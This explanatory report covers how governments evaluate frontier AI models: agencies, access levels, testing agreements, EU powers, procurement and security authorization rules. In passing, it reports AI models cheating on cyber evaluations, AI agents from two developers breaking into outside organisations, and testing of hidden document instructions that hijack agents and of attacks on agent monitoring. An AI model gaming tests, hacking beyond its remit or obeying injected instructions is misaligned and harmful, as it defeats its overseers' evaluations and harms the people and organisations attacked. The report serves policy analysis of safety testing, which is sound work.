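# Government IT and security rules and the state's capacity to evaluate frontier AI

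## Who tests frontier AI for governments, and which rules bind them

Government evaluation of frontier AI is the testing of the most capable general-purpose AI models by public bodies. Evaluators want to know what a model can do (such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen), how it behaves when it works without supervision, and whether its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Britain founded the first government institute for this work, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. According to its own timeline, the institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others soon set up bodies of their own.

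These evaluators work for the state, so they must follow its rules. A private researcher can test a chatbot by opening an account, but a government employee may first need a lawful way to buy or borrow the service, a computer system that a security official has approved, a clearance if the questions are secret, and some assurance that neither the supplier nor the software is banned. Officials wrote most of these rules with email, cloud storage and weapons parts in mind. The evidence on how much the rules hold back AI testing, compared with other obstacles, differs from one step of a test to the next.

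### The testers

In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. It was founded as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been officially renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate. Nearly all of the centre's published work carries the older name, CAISI.

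CAISI's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Other agencies handle classified work, and CAISI coordinates with them through TRAINS, a taskforce it chairs. A March briefing by NIST (2026) lists the other members as the Departments of Homeland Security and Energy, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI's place in government is unsettled. It had no permanent director in November 2026, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) cites two anonymous former officials who said its staff were recently asked to report informally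 to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, also based on unnamed officials.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cyber agency, covers the classified side. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a secret threshold, and also sets the standard for that decision. Mingyan Liu criticises this concentration of authority in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Its scientists are among the few people who may lawfully know whether a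 model's answer about weapon design is right.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian government networks and advises operators of infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. It takes part in TRAINS through its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, but its main role is to use results and tools. The executive order directs CISA to help agencies and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, which may include covered frontier models (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*).

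Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff, according to its website. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

Unlike the other bodies described here, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. The EU's AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, and a developer that refuses can be fined. None of the other bodies has the formal power to do this to an unwilling developer.

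### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test, and structuring it takes most of the work. The evaluator starts from a threat, such as a criminal of modest skill using a model to break into a company, and turns it into tasks with outcomes that someone can check. The model usually attempts these tasks in a sandbox, which is a set of isolated computers, with scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Because models answer differently each time, the evaluator runs every task many times, then scores the results, reads the transcripts and compares the scores with those of earlier models or human experts.

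Testing frontier AI can take extensive preparation. According to NIST, CAISI staff built an imitation of Google Workspace from scratch and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, so they could test whether hidden instructions in a document can take over an AI agent. They also built a system that attacks models by evolutionary search. It tries many attacks, keeps and varies the ones that work best, and measures how much each model withstands. To test cyber capability, the AI Security Institute had seven models carry out extended attacks on two imitation networks built for the purpose. Other studies measure "uplift", which is how much better people with a model's help do at a dangerous task than people without it. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

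UK AISI found in 2026 that capping the computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, so a test with too low a cap understates the danger. It also found models cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores. A competent test therefore needs plenty of computing, software that changes every few weeks, a tightly controlled network and people with time to read transcripts. Government IT rules apply to nearly all of these.

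### What each level of access allows

The conclusions an evaluator can draw depend heavily on the access the developer provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort types of access by depth in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Evaluators with the least access can test only the public product. Its safeguards may hide the underlying model's capabilities, query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics, and the test comes too late to influence the release.

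An interface to an unreleased model solves the timing problem. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends it questions through an API, a connection that lets one program query another. With this "black-box" access, the evaluator sees the model's outputs and sometimes its written reasoning, which helps to tell a refusal from an inability. Black-box access is weak at finding rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who samples a thousand answers has about a 37% chance of seeing no dangerous ones (0.999^1,000). Deeper, "grey-box" access may include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which let the evaluator estimate such a rate far more directly. It may also allow fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data and can draw out abilities that questions alone miss.

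When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, the evaluator learns very little about what the model knows. Someone who later finds a way round the safeguards will get that knowledge. To help evaluators test for this, developers can reduce the safeguards by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or by switching off the filters around the model. Either gives a better estimate of the worst case, but access is also more dangerous because a malicious evaluator could use the model for a real attack.

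An evaluator who has the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run the model on their own machines, look inside it while it works and retrain it. Hurel and colleagues include the weights in their definition of "white-box" access, whereas Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can do much white-box work through an interface while the weights stay with the developer. The difference matters a great deal to a government, because an agency that holds the weights can put secret questions to the model without the developer seeing them, but it must then find and secure the computers. Developers are cautious about sharing the weights because anyone who has them has the product. Model theft is the first of seven security risks that Hurel and colleagues list in their paper. Google supported the paper, which leaves government regulators out of its scope.

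Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. Anyone can download these models, so a government can test them without asking the developer. According to NIST, CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026.

Time and background information matter as much as depth. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have sometimes been more generous with information. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

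In a newer arrangement, evaluators work inside the company, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials by non-governmental evaluators. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company, though they could not query the model responsible.

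### The main kinds of rule

The Federal Acquisition Regulation sets purchasing rules for US federal agencies. To protect public money and give rival bidders a fair chance, it broadly requires competition between suppliers, published criteria and a check that the winner is fit to do the job. It applies when an agency spends its budget under a contract, so it mostly doesn't cover access that a developer gives for free under a testing agreement.

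Federal agencies need an authorization to operate for each information system they run, which is separate from the system's purchase. Staff first rate how much harm would result if outsiders read the data, altered it or cut off access to it. They then choose matching security controls from a NIST catalogue, put them in place and have an assessor check them. Finally, a senior official signs the authorization, accepting the remaining risk. The procedure protects the agency's data and anything else on its network. It suits an evaluator's test rig poorly because the rig's contents change with every new model.

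FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, does part of this work once for each cloud service so that many agencies can reuse the result. It covers unclassified information, and each agency still signs its own authorization. According to Tillipman, FedRAMP began as guidance from the White House budget office, became in practice a requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and only later became law.

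The Pentagon adds its own scale, the cloud impact levels. Level 2 covers public or low-risk information, and level 4 covers controlled unclassified information. Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information, including that of some national security systems. Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. At higher levels, the Pentagon requires more separation between its data and the cloud company's other customers, and fewer services qualify.

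Agencies must keep secret information on classified networks, separate from the public internet. Users need a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a job-related need to see the material. These rules protect sources, plans and weapons knowledge, but they also cut evaluators off from much of what a modern test relies on, such as a developer's online interface or new software packages.

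Governments use supplier bans, which apply to a company, and tool bans, which apply to a product, as when an agency forbids a Chinese chatbot on its devices. Both are meant to prevent spying or sabotage through products and services the government uses. The strongest American supplier ban is the supply-chain risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers security, which bars it from some or all covered contracts. The Pentagon designated Anthropic in 2026 after what Tillipman describes as a contract dispute. Courts have since ruled both for and against the designation, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

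Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries, to preserve a military or technological lead. Under American law, revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, even in conversation, is a "deemed export" to that person's country. For an institute that recruits researchers from abroad or shares test methods with an ally, this rule can matter more than the controls on transfers across borders.

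Britain has counterparts to most of these, including the Procurement Act 2023, security vetting and a three-tier classification scheme (Official, Secret and Top Secret). Most of the public record on how such rules affect AI testing is American.

### Using a model and testing it

A civil servant who drafts letters with a chatbot wants a stable product that has its safeguards on and keeps government data private. An evaluator who attacks models to test them mostly uses invented material, and wants access to a model that may not be on sale yet, preferably with its safeguards off.

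NIST's enterprise AI programme reviews suppliers' licences, negotiates terms of service and keeps a catalogue of approved tools for staff. CAISI, which is also part of NIST, works through memoranda of understanding with developers. These give it what NIST's briefing calls "privileged access to models pre and post deployment". They also waive the terms of service so that CAISI's staff may try to break the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer's terms would normally forbid.

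Whether a rule written for use also applies to testing often depends on its wording. FedRAMP covers cloud services that handle federal information, which federal policy defines so broadly that test questions written by a CAISI employee would seem to count. On that reading, a developer's interface would need authorization before CAISI could send it any questions. A lawyer could argue that the developer is the subject of the test and provides no service on the agency's behalf. The requirement for an authorization to operate leaves less room for argument, because an agency system needs approval whatever it is used for, including running test software.

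Government testing of AI can also be a step towards buying it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support evaluations for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI. Tillipman expects testing and buying to overlap more often, because few agencies can judge a frontier model themselves and most will rely on someone else's assessment.

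The place where the model runs is usually the best first guide to which rules will come up.

| Access | Where the model runs | Rules most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Servers of the developer or a cloud company | Purchasing law, FedRAMP, supplier and tool bans |
| Interface to an unreleased model | Usually the developer's servers | The testing agreement, possibly FedRAMP; secrecy rules if the questions are classified |
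| Version with reduced safeguards | Usually the developer's servers | As above, with stricter handling of dangerous outputs and possibly export controls |
| Weights | Machines that the government or its contractor controls | Authorization to operate, Pentagon impact levels or classified-network rules, bans, export controls |

### What set the limit?

A rule is only one possible reason that a government test does not happen, or happens late or badly. The agency may have lacked money, staff or the legal power to require the test, or the developer may have refused.

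Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI before releasing it on 1 September 2026, although it gave similar American organisations access for testing, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such testing. UK AISI seems to have regained pre-release access soon afterwards, since its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) covers a pre-release version of the successor, Mythos 5.2.

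That case also shows how the possible causes overlap. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a developer to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release. A developer's refusal is final only because of this lack of legal power. Rules and staffing overlap in the same way. If a security approval takes a year because two people handle the whole queue, the delay comes from both the rule requiring approval and the shortage of staff.

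One way to check whether a rule prevented a test is to ask whether the test would have gone ahead without the rule, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can run that experiment, but comparisons come close. One agency may manage to run tests under a rule that another blames for its delays. Testing an open-weight model such as DeepSeek doesn't require the developer's consent, so anything that still hampers the test must come from the government's side. Access alone is not enough, so *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats power, access, adequacy and independence as separate things to look for.

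Political instruction doesn't fit any of the four suspects well. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order, but the testing continued.

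## Obtaining the model: agreements, purchases and legal powers

A government evaluator can obtain a frontier model by signing a testing agreement with the developer, buying access as a customer, downloading the weights if the developer has published them, or using a legal power to demand access. So far, governments have tested unreleased models mainly through agreements.

| Route | Who can refuse | Depth of access | Do purchasing rules apply? |
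|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The developer | Whatever the developer grants, which can include an unreleased model with reduced safeguards | Generally not, if the government pays nothing |
| Purchase | The seller | Usually the public product with its safeguards on | Yes |
| Public weights | Nobody outside the government | The weights themselves, but only after release | Not to the download, but they do apply to any computers the agency buys or rents to run the model |
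| Legal power (the EU's AI Act) | Nobody lawfully, though a developer may contest the request or risk a fine | An interface, source code and possibly more | Not to the access itself |

### Voluntary agreements

The American agreements date from August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding that are not legally binding. If a developer changed its mind, CAISI could therefore not go to court to get the model.

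CAISI later renegotiated both deals, and in May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models. The total also seems to include tests of models already on sale, but NIST gives no breakdown. It says developers "frequently" supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but gives no figure. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the five companies as every major American frontier lab, which leaves out Meta.

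The legal form matters because purchasing rules apply when the government spends money. If neither side pays the other, CAISI has bought nothing, so it doesn't have to hold a competition between suppliers, and no losing bidder can delay the work with a protest. The 2024 memoranda most naturally read as unpaid arrangements of this kind. For the 2026 deals, this is an inference, because NIST's announcement calls them only "agreements" and does not give their legal form. If CAISI promised to pay for computing time under one of them, purchasing rules could apply to that part.

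CAISI also uses a more formal instrument, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). It has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for secure computation across organisations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*). Under federal technology-transfer law, a government laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities to a CRADA but cannot pay its partner, and the statute expressly distinguishes CRADAs from procurement contracts. An agency can therefore get firmer terms than a memorandum offers, for example on who owns the results, without starting a purchase.

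Anthropic's case is good evidence that the government handles testing models separately from buying them. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, and the administration planned to phase out government use of its tools over six months. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Anthropic's renegotiated testing agreement with CAISI was nonetheless still in place.

UK AISI also depends on consent. This allowed it to carry out 30 assessments by the end of 2025, but the developer sets the terms, as shown by the hurried test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the refusal to provide Mythos 5.1. Allies may offer some help. In 2024 NIST said that the American institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart when suggesting safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not amount to a right to test the models.

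Another weakness is that CAISI had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026, and bills to give it one had not passed. The testing programme could therefore end after a change of commerce secretary, even if developers kept their commitments.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The United States once compelled developers to share information. According to *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024), the Biden administration would require companies to report safety tests under the Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. Officials would have received the companies' results but no right to run tests themselves. President Trump rescinded the underlying executive order in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

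The provisions on testing frontier models are in Section 3 of Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026.

Section 3(a) gives the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests that also sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. Before designating a model, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. The order does not include NIST in that list, though NIST has input into the design of the process. NIST's role in the design was added late. The earlier draft did not route the Commerce Department's role through NIST's director, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement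 last month* (2026).

The threshold concerns only cyber capability. CAISI also tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons, but a model that could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order's access scheme if it was poor at hacking.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it if it does, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive it, and they may receive it well before the public does. A developer that offered the government only a week would still meet the wording. Breaking Defense (2026) described the period slightly differently, as 30 days before publication.

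The draft order had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House called off a signing ceremony for that version at the last minute, reportedly after phone calls from industry figures, and Trump signed the 30-day version twelve days later. The shorter period may matter less than it seems for a routine test, because 30 calendar days contain about 21 working days, close to the 20 in the EU's code of practice. But the evaluators would need the full 30 days, and software that was ready on the first day.

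The order does not specify the depth of access or mention weights, reduced safeguards or a model's written reasoning. It does list conditions that protect the developer, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure. The framework could have specified the depth of access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials completed it by the August deadline, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

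Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part under this order and still release its model.

Breaking Defense argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to build its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. This is right about designation, since the NSA director can decide that a model is covered without a request from its developer. But developers can still withhold unreleased models, and without their cooperation the agency can run the benchmark only on products already on sale and weights already published.

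The Congressional Research Service identifies the same gap and adds that the criteria may be too narrow and the review too short to find the risks. It notes that bills before Congress would make pre-deployment testing mandatory for some models. The administration has not moved toward mandatory testing. In September 2026, six companies, including Meta, signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

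### The European power to demand access

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, which the American and British testers lack. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model when it is checking whether the developer complies with the Act and the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The text on ai-act-law.eu requires the office to consult the board of member states' representatives first, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do the testing.

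Under Article 92, the Commission may ask for access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code is the software that trains or runs a model. The article does not name the weights, which are separate. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules covered the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. An implementing regulation published on EUR-Lex now requires the Commission to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions of access. An evaluator at the AI Office therefore has to work out in advance which version of the model the test needs, and with which safeguards, then justify that in a legal document, whereas an evaluator who works by agreement can change the request by email.

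A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for denying access, but the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 101* lists failure to provide access among the grounds for the 3% fine.

The Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market, so it is better suited to models already on the market than to those still in development. A regulator that wanted to test a model months before release, or a model that its developer used only internally, could expect a dispute over whether the Act applied.

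The power took effect on 2 August 2026, a date the European Commission had played down beforehand. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, Commission officials call informal "technical compliance dialogues" their first choice and reserve the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The AI Office took its first known enforcement step that autumn, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations. It sent both companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.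 An information request falls short of a demand for the model but can lead to one, because inadequate answers are one of the two grounds for an evaluation. No demand for model access under Article 92 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

#### How the EU obtained Mythos

In May 2026, OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new restricted model for testing. Anthropic had announced in April that its model Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because of the short notice. A Commission spokesman said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, it would ensure access to Mythos "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

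In June Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model, and the two discussed how ENISA could use it securely (Agence Europe, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* put the wait at five months from the first announcement and more than three from the agreement in principle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its release.

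ENISA, which received Mythos, is separate from the AI Office and does not hold the Article 92 power. Its findings may still reach the regulator, because ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office. Nothing public shows that the AI Office tested Mythos itself, and neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration ENISA received. If all the model's safeguards were on, ENISA may learn more about those safeguards than about what the model can do without them.

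It is unclear whether the legal power helped. Anthropic agreed in principle two months before the power took effect in August, and OpenAI cooperated earlier still, so neither company was under a legal order. But both knew the date was coming, and Commission officials had publicly linked it to Mythos. The Commission has not said whether this pressure was decisive. The UK, which has no such power, was refused Mythos 5.1 in the same month that ENISA began testing Mythos 5. This suggests that the power may have helped, but the versions were different, and Mythos 5 was no longer new by then.

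The long wait between June and September may also have happened because the talks were about secure access arrangements. A legal power to demand the model would not have made those arrangements unnecessary, because a regulator still needs somewhere safe to use a dangerous model.

Some officials want to go further, and Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the labs. Lena considers access necessary but not enough, because developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means and when they have tested enough, and the law does not require them to disclose those choices as decisions.

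### Public weights and ordinary purchases

Downloading published weights is the only route that no company can refuse. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, whose Chinese developer, Z.ai, released the weights on 16 June 2026. Evaluators can then use all the access that weights allow without telling the developer. They still have to read the licence and find enough computing power, and the purchasing rules apply if they buy or rent it.

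The drawback is that the evaluator gets the model at the same time as everyone else, including criminals. If tests then find a danger, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. This route is also unavailable for Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose developers have not released the weights.

An agency can also buy access, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation then applies, and it does not suit testing very well. Competitive purchasing makes sense when several products might meet the government's need, but an evaluator studying Mythos cannot accept a cheaper rival instead. An agency can buy from a single supplier if officials justify it, and larger purchases need more paperwork. The justification and paperwork may be trivial for a few thousand questions to a public chatbot but substantial for months of heavy use by teams of agents.

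The bigger problem is that a standard subscription comes with the safeguards on, limits on use and the ordinary terms of service, so a company can close the account of an evaluator who tries to break the safeguards. The agency could negotiate better terms, but it would then be paying for what CAISI already gets under its agreements. NIST's accounts of CAISI's work focus on agreements and published weights, and there is little public evidence of government evaluators buying access to frontier models just to test them, so it is hard to say how much purchasing law would slow them down. Buying makes most sense for testing the product itself, for example whether the version that agencies use resists hidden instructions in a document.

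### Procurement as pressure

Procurement could also help evaluators indirectly. Tillipman argues that the government can make testing compulsory in practice by making it a condition of federal business. Congress could do this by statute, as it did when it required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. That rule changed the whole market because suppliers found it cheaper to build one accessible product than two. The White House could set this condition through purchasing policy and standard contract clauses, or a single agency could write it into a request for bids without any new law or regulation.

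A request for bids can use the condition as a "floor", which excludes any company that has not taken part in government testing, or as a "discriminator", which gives a better score to companies that have. Tillipman expects the softer version to come first and harden later. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors followed a similar course. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract requirement.

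Federal purchasing terms can also reach companies that never sign a federal contract. Many agencies get AI as part of another firm's product, and the main contractor can pass its obligations down to the model's developer. A Department of Energy clause on politically "unbiased" AI already binds subcontractors at every level.

The mechanism is plausible, and Tillipman's examples show the government using it for other purposes, but her evidence that it works for frontier testing is weaker. She points out that OpenAI promised to comply with the June order within days and that Anthropic praised the order. But both companies had been giving the government their models since 2024, well before the Anthropic dispute showed what could happen to a company that defied a federal customer.

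The agreements that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI in May 2026 are a better test of Tillipman's account. They came two months after the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which fits her account. But Tom's Hardware notes that they also came a day after reports that the administration was considering a mandatory review of new models. The companies may have signed to show that voluntary testing was enough, a motive Tillipman also mentions. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell which explanation is right.

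Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer will sometimes give up federal business to keep a commitment. The Pentagon used its power as a customer about as hard as it could, and Anthropic still refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons. But testing is a much smaller request, and Anthropic kept up its agreement with CAISI throughout the dispute. The threat of losing contracts would probably work better on a company that found testing inconvenient than on one that objected to it in principle.

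Suppliers also pushed back on the June order with some success, since the access period fell from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it. The government also has powers beyond procurement. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that saw this happen may agree to testing for reasons unrelated to its federal sales.

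Tillipman's argument is still a forecast, since she cites no request for bids that makes frontier testing a condition. If agencies start writing such conditions, testing will come under the purchasing rules that CAISI's agreements have so far avoided. Bidders could challenge the published terms, although Tillipman doubts that a challenge could reach the classified benchmark behind them. Such conditions would also put no pressure on developers with no American government customers, direct or indirect.

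Her mechanism is better at getting companies to take part than at getting evaluators good access. If a contract's only criterion is whether a model has "gone through" government testing, a developer gets the same credit for giving evaluators three days with the public version as for giving them a month with the safeguards off. To get the longer, less restricted access, a contracting officer would have to specify the version, the state of its safeguards and the number of days, and would probably need CAISI's help to know what to ask for.

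## Getting security approval to run the model on government systems

An agency that has obtained a model, or permission to query one, still needs approved computers to run the test. In the United States, this approval is called an authorization to operate (ATO). Agencies follow the same NIST procedure for a payroll database and for a test system in which an AI agent attacks a simulated company, so a cyber evaluator may have to explain to a security office why the system contains attack tools.

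### The steps of an authorization

Staff first set the system's boundary by deciding which machines, connections and data the approval will cover. They then rate the possible harm from a loss of confidentiality, accuracy or availability, separately for each, as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings sets the level for the whole system.

A test rig can end up at a higher security level than its owners expect. Little harm would follow if an imitation network went down for a week or someone stole its invented files, but the rig may also hold a developer's confidential information about an unreleased model, or working attacks on real, unpatched software. Either could raise the confidentiality rating, and the entire rig would then have to meet the stricter standard. Evaluators can avoid some of this by keeping the sensitive material on a separate, smaller system.

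The level determines a starting list of security controls, with nearly 300 at the moderate level. Staff may drop or replace controls that don't suit the system if they justify the change, and evaluators need that freedom. One standard control calls for software that finds and removes malicious code, which could delete the attack tools that a cyber evaluation produces. Others require approval before anyone changes the software, but an evaluation team may update its scaffolding several times a week. A reasonable substitute is to isolate the rig from every other network, so that activity on it can't affect other systems.

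Staff describe the system's controls in a security plan, and an assessor lists any weaknesses. A senior official can then approve the system, refuse, or approve it with conditions and a deadline for fixing the weaknesses.

*Outpaced*, a study of military software approval by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the first half of the process takes the most time and that reforms have barely changed it. If the halves follow NIST's order, much of the delay comes before the assessor arrives, while staff are still rating data and arguing over controls. The study also traces delays to the competing incentives of the people involved. In AI testing, the official who signs the approval would have reason to be cautious, because they answer for a breach but gain little from a successful evaluation.

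After a system is approved, staff keep scanning it for weaknesses and report any changes. A significant change can trigger a reassessment, and every new model could count as one.

### Where FedRAMP shortens the path

FedRAMP's shared assessment of a cloud service reduces the work each agency must do before it signs its own ATO. The agency checks only the controls it is still responsible for, such as who may log in and what data they may enter. In May 2026 FedRAMP began calling its approvals "certifications", which makes them easier to tell apart from an agency's authorization.

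FedRAMP (2026) now sorts services into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, while B, C and D roughly correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels. A company can get Class A without an agency sponsor. Companies can reach the higher classes by an older route called Rev5, or by a newer one called 20x, which replaces much of the written description with automated checks of measurable security indicators. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026).

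Official figures for authorization times have fallen sharply, but they cover different parts of the process. GSA (2025) says that authorizations took over a year on average when the White House budget office ordered reforms in 2024, and about five weeks by August 2025. The five weeks are the typical review time for services in FedRAMP's own queue, according to a July 2025 FedRAMP post. By September, FedRAMP had cut the final review on the Rev5 route to under 30 days. The recent figures exclude the months a company may spend preparing and the agency's own ATO afterwards.

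The 20x route has a short record. FedRAMP opened a pilot at the Moderate level on 18 November 2025, limited the first group to three participants so that it could work quickly, and granted the first approvals on 6 March 2026. The regular Class C route opened on 31 August 2026, and the search company Perplexity received the first certification about two months later (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). By then, nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. Class D was due to begin only as a pilot in late 2026.

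Public figures for the agency's own ATO are much vaguer. In April 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said that approving software for military networks took months or years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate*. GAO's *Cloud Security*, a 2024 review by Congress's auditor, also found limited data on what agencies and companies had spent on FedRAMP authorizations.

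#### The fast track for AI services

In August 2025, FedRAMP began prioritising some AI services. To qualify, a service must offer a conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, keep government data separate, and have the account controls that large organisations expect. It must be on sale through GSA's standard contracts, and either five large agencies must want it or the government's council of chief information officers must recommend it. The company must also be able to meet FedRAMP's 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

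GSA (2025) said the 20x process cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks". But the two months are an entry condition, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the list, took longer to reach the Moderate level, which many agencies need. OpenAI planned to complete the Low level by early November 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate level on 27 April 2026, about eight months after the fast track opened.

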